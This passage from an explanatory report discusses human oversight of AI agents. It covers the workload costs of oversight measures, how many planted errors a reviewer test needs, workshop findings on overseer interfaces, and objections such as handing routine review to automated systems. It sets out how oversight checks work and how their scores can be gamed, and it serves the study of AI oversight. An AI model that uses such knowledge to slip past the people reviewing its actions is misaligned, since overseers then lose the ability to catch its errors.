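| Aids after an absence | Less time spent reconstructing events; developers have to build them |
| Planted errors | Extra cases to review, and someone to write and remove them |
| Rotation and breaks | More handovers and more trained staff |
| Protected practice | Time away from ordinary cases |
| No output targets | No new task, but probably fewer cases per person |

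A company that adds all of them without reducing the number of decisions could exhaust the people it wants to help. So the proposal also includes limits on what agents may do alone and automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement.

### How many planted errors a test needs

A planted error is a known mistake that a company inserts into the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches it. Suppose a company wants to tell a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors from one who catches 40 percent. It plants *n* errors and sets a pass mark of *k*. If a reviewer catches each error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

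P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* errors the reviewer catches.

| Planted errors | Pass mark | 80% reviewer fails | 40% reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 26% | 9% |
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 5% |
| 17 | 11 | 4% | 3% |

With five errors, the company would wrongly fail a good reviewer about one time in four. Seventeen is the smallest number of errors that keeps the chance of each kind of mistake below 5 percent.

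If the reviewer handles 200 cases a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, the test takes nearly nine working days. Planting an error in one in 20 would cut this to two days, but people notice errors more readily when they are common, so the test could overstate how well the reviewer catches errors in normal work. Results collected over nine days are also a poor guide to how tired the reviewer is on a given afternoon.

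Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence, because even the good reviewer misses one in five. It may justify a ten-minute break, which is a minor interruption, but not compulsory retraining.

The planted errors must resemble real ones, and the company must ensure that none takes effect if the reviewer approves it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge performance. If they did, reviewers would have a reason to learn what planted errors look like, and their scores could rise while they missed as many real errors as before.

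### What overseers want from the work

A reviewer also needs a reason to care about the job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had graded in psychology or computer science. Each group had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer, and later designed a better interface on paper.

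Most participants began regrading every answer themselves. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. One had a better experience by focusing on students who might fail because of an AI error.

The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people doing the same work. Two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, because these drew them back into grading, and kept only a button to finish the whole task. The groups' designs also included filters for borderline cases, reminders to take breaks, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers.

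Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to SMART, a theory of work design which holds that good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, involves other people and makes tolerable demands. They use this to derive twelve considerations for designers. One is to show overseers the effect of their interventions, such as how many students passed because of a correction.

The workshops did not test whether the new designs help people catch more errors, and some designs could lead them to catch fewer. Participants liked to check easy or fun answers, which may not be the ones the AI gets wrong. One group wanted the AI to look like a penguin, and Faas and colleagues caution that a human or animal appearance could increase bias. Dropping the accept button also removes the record that somebody looked at each case, so this design would not suit decisions that legally need individual approval.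 For grading, checking a random sample as well as the borderline cases would reveal errors that nobody expected.

### Objections to the proposal

Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views. One is that agents have modest effects on thinking and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. This is a good reason to expect oversight to be hard, but it does not show that skills decay, and the mixed evidence gives some support to the view that the effects are modest.

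According to the proposal, better explanations and logs help but are not enough, although some hold that they will solve the problem. Explanations can themselves mislead, and no interface can shorten an exhausting shift or give a reviewer missing expertise.

The last objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. The proposal's answer is that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while existing rules require oversight now. Training on human preferences can't be the whole solution either, because people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

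A stronger objection is that the system should do routine oversight because people are poor at it. Friction and breaks would have to improve human performance enormously to close the gap between Anthropic's testers and its automated reviewer. Riva and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. On this view, people should set the agent's limits, approve plans and decide the few cases with the largest consequences.

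This is the better policy for frequent, similar decisions where a company has measured how well both people and the software perform. It is less convincing where a person has information that the software lacks. The same meta-analysis found that combining the two tended to help when people outperformed the AI alone. The policy also leaves people with rarer, harder decisions and less practice at making them, as Bainbridge described. A company that moves routine approvals to software could therefore use some of the time it saves for practice, fuller briefings and steps that slow people down on the decisions that remain.
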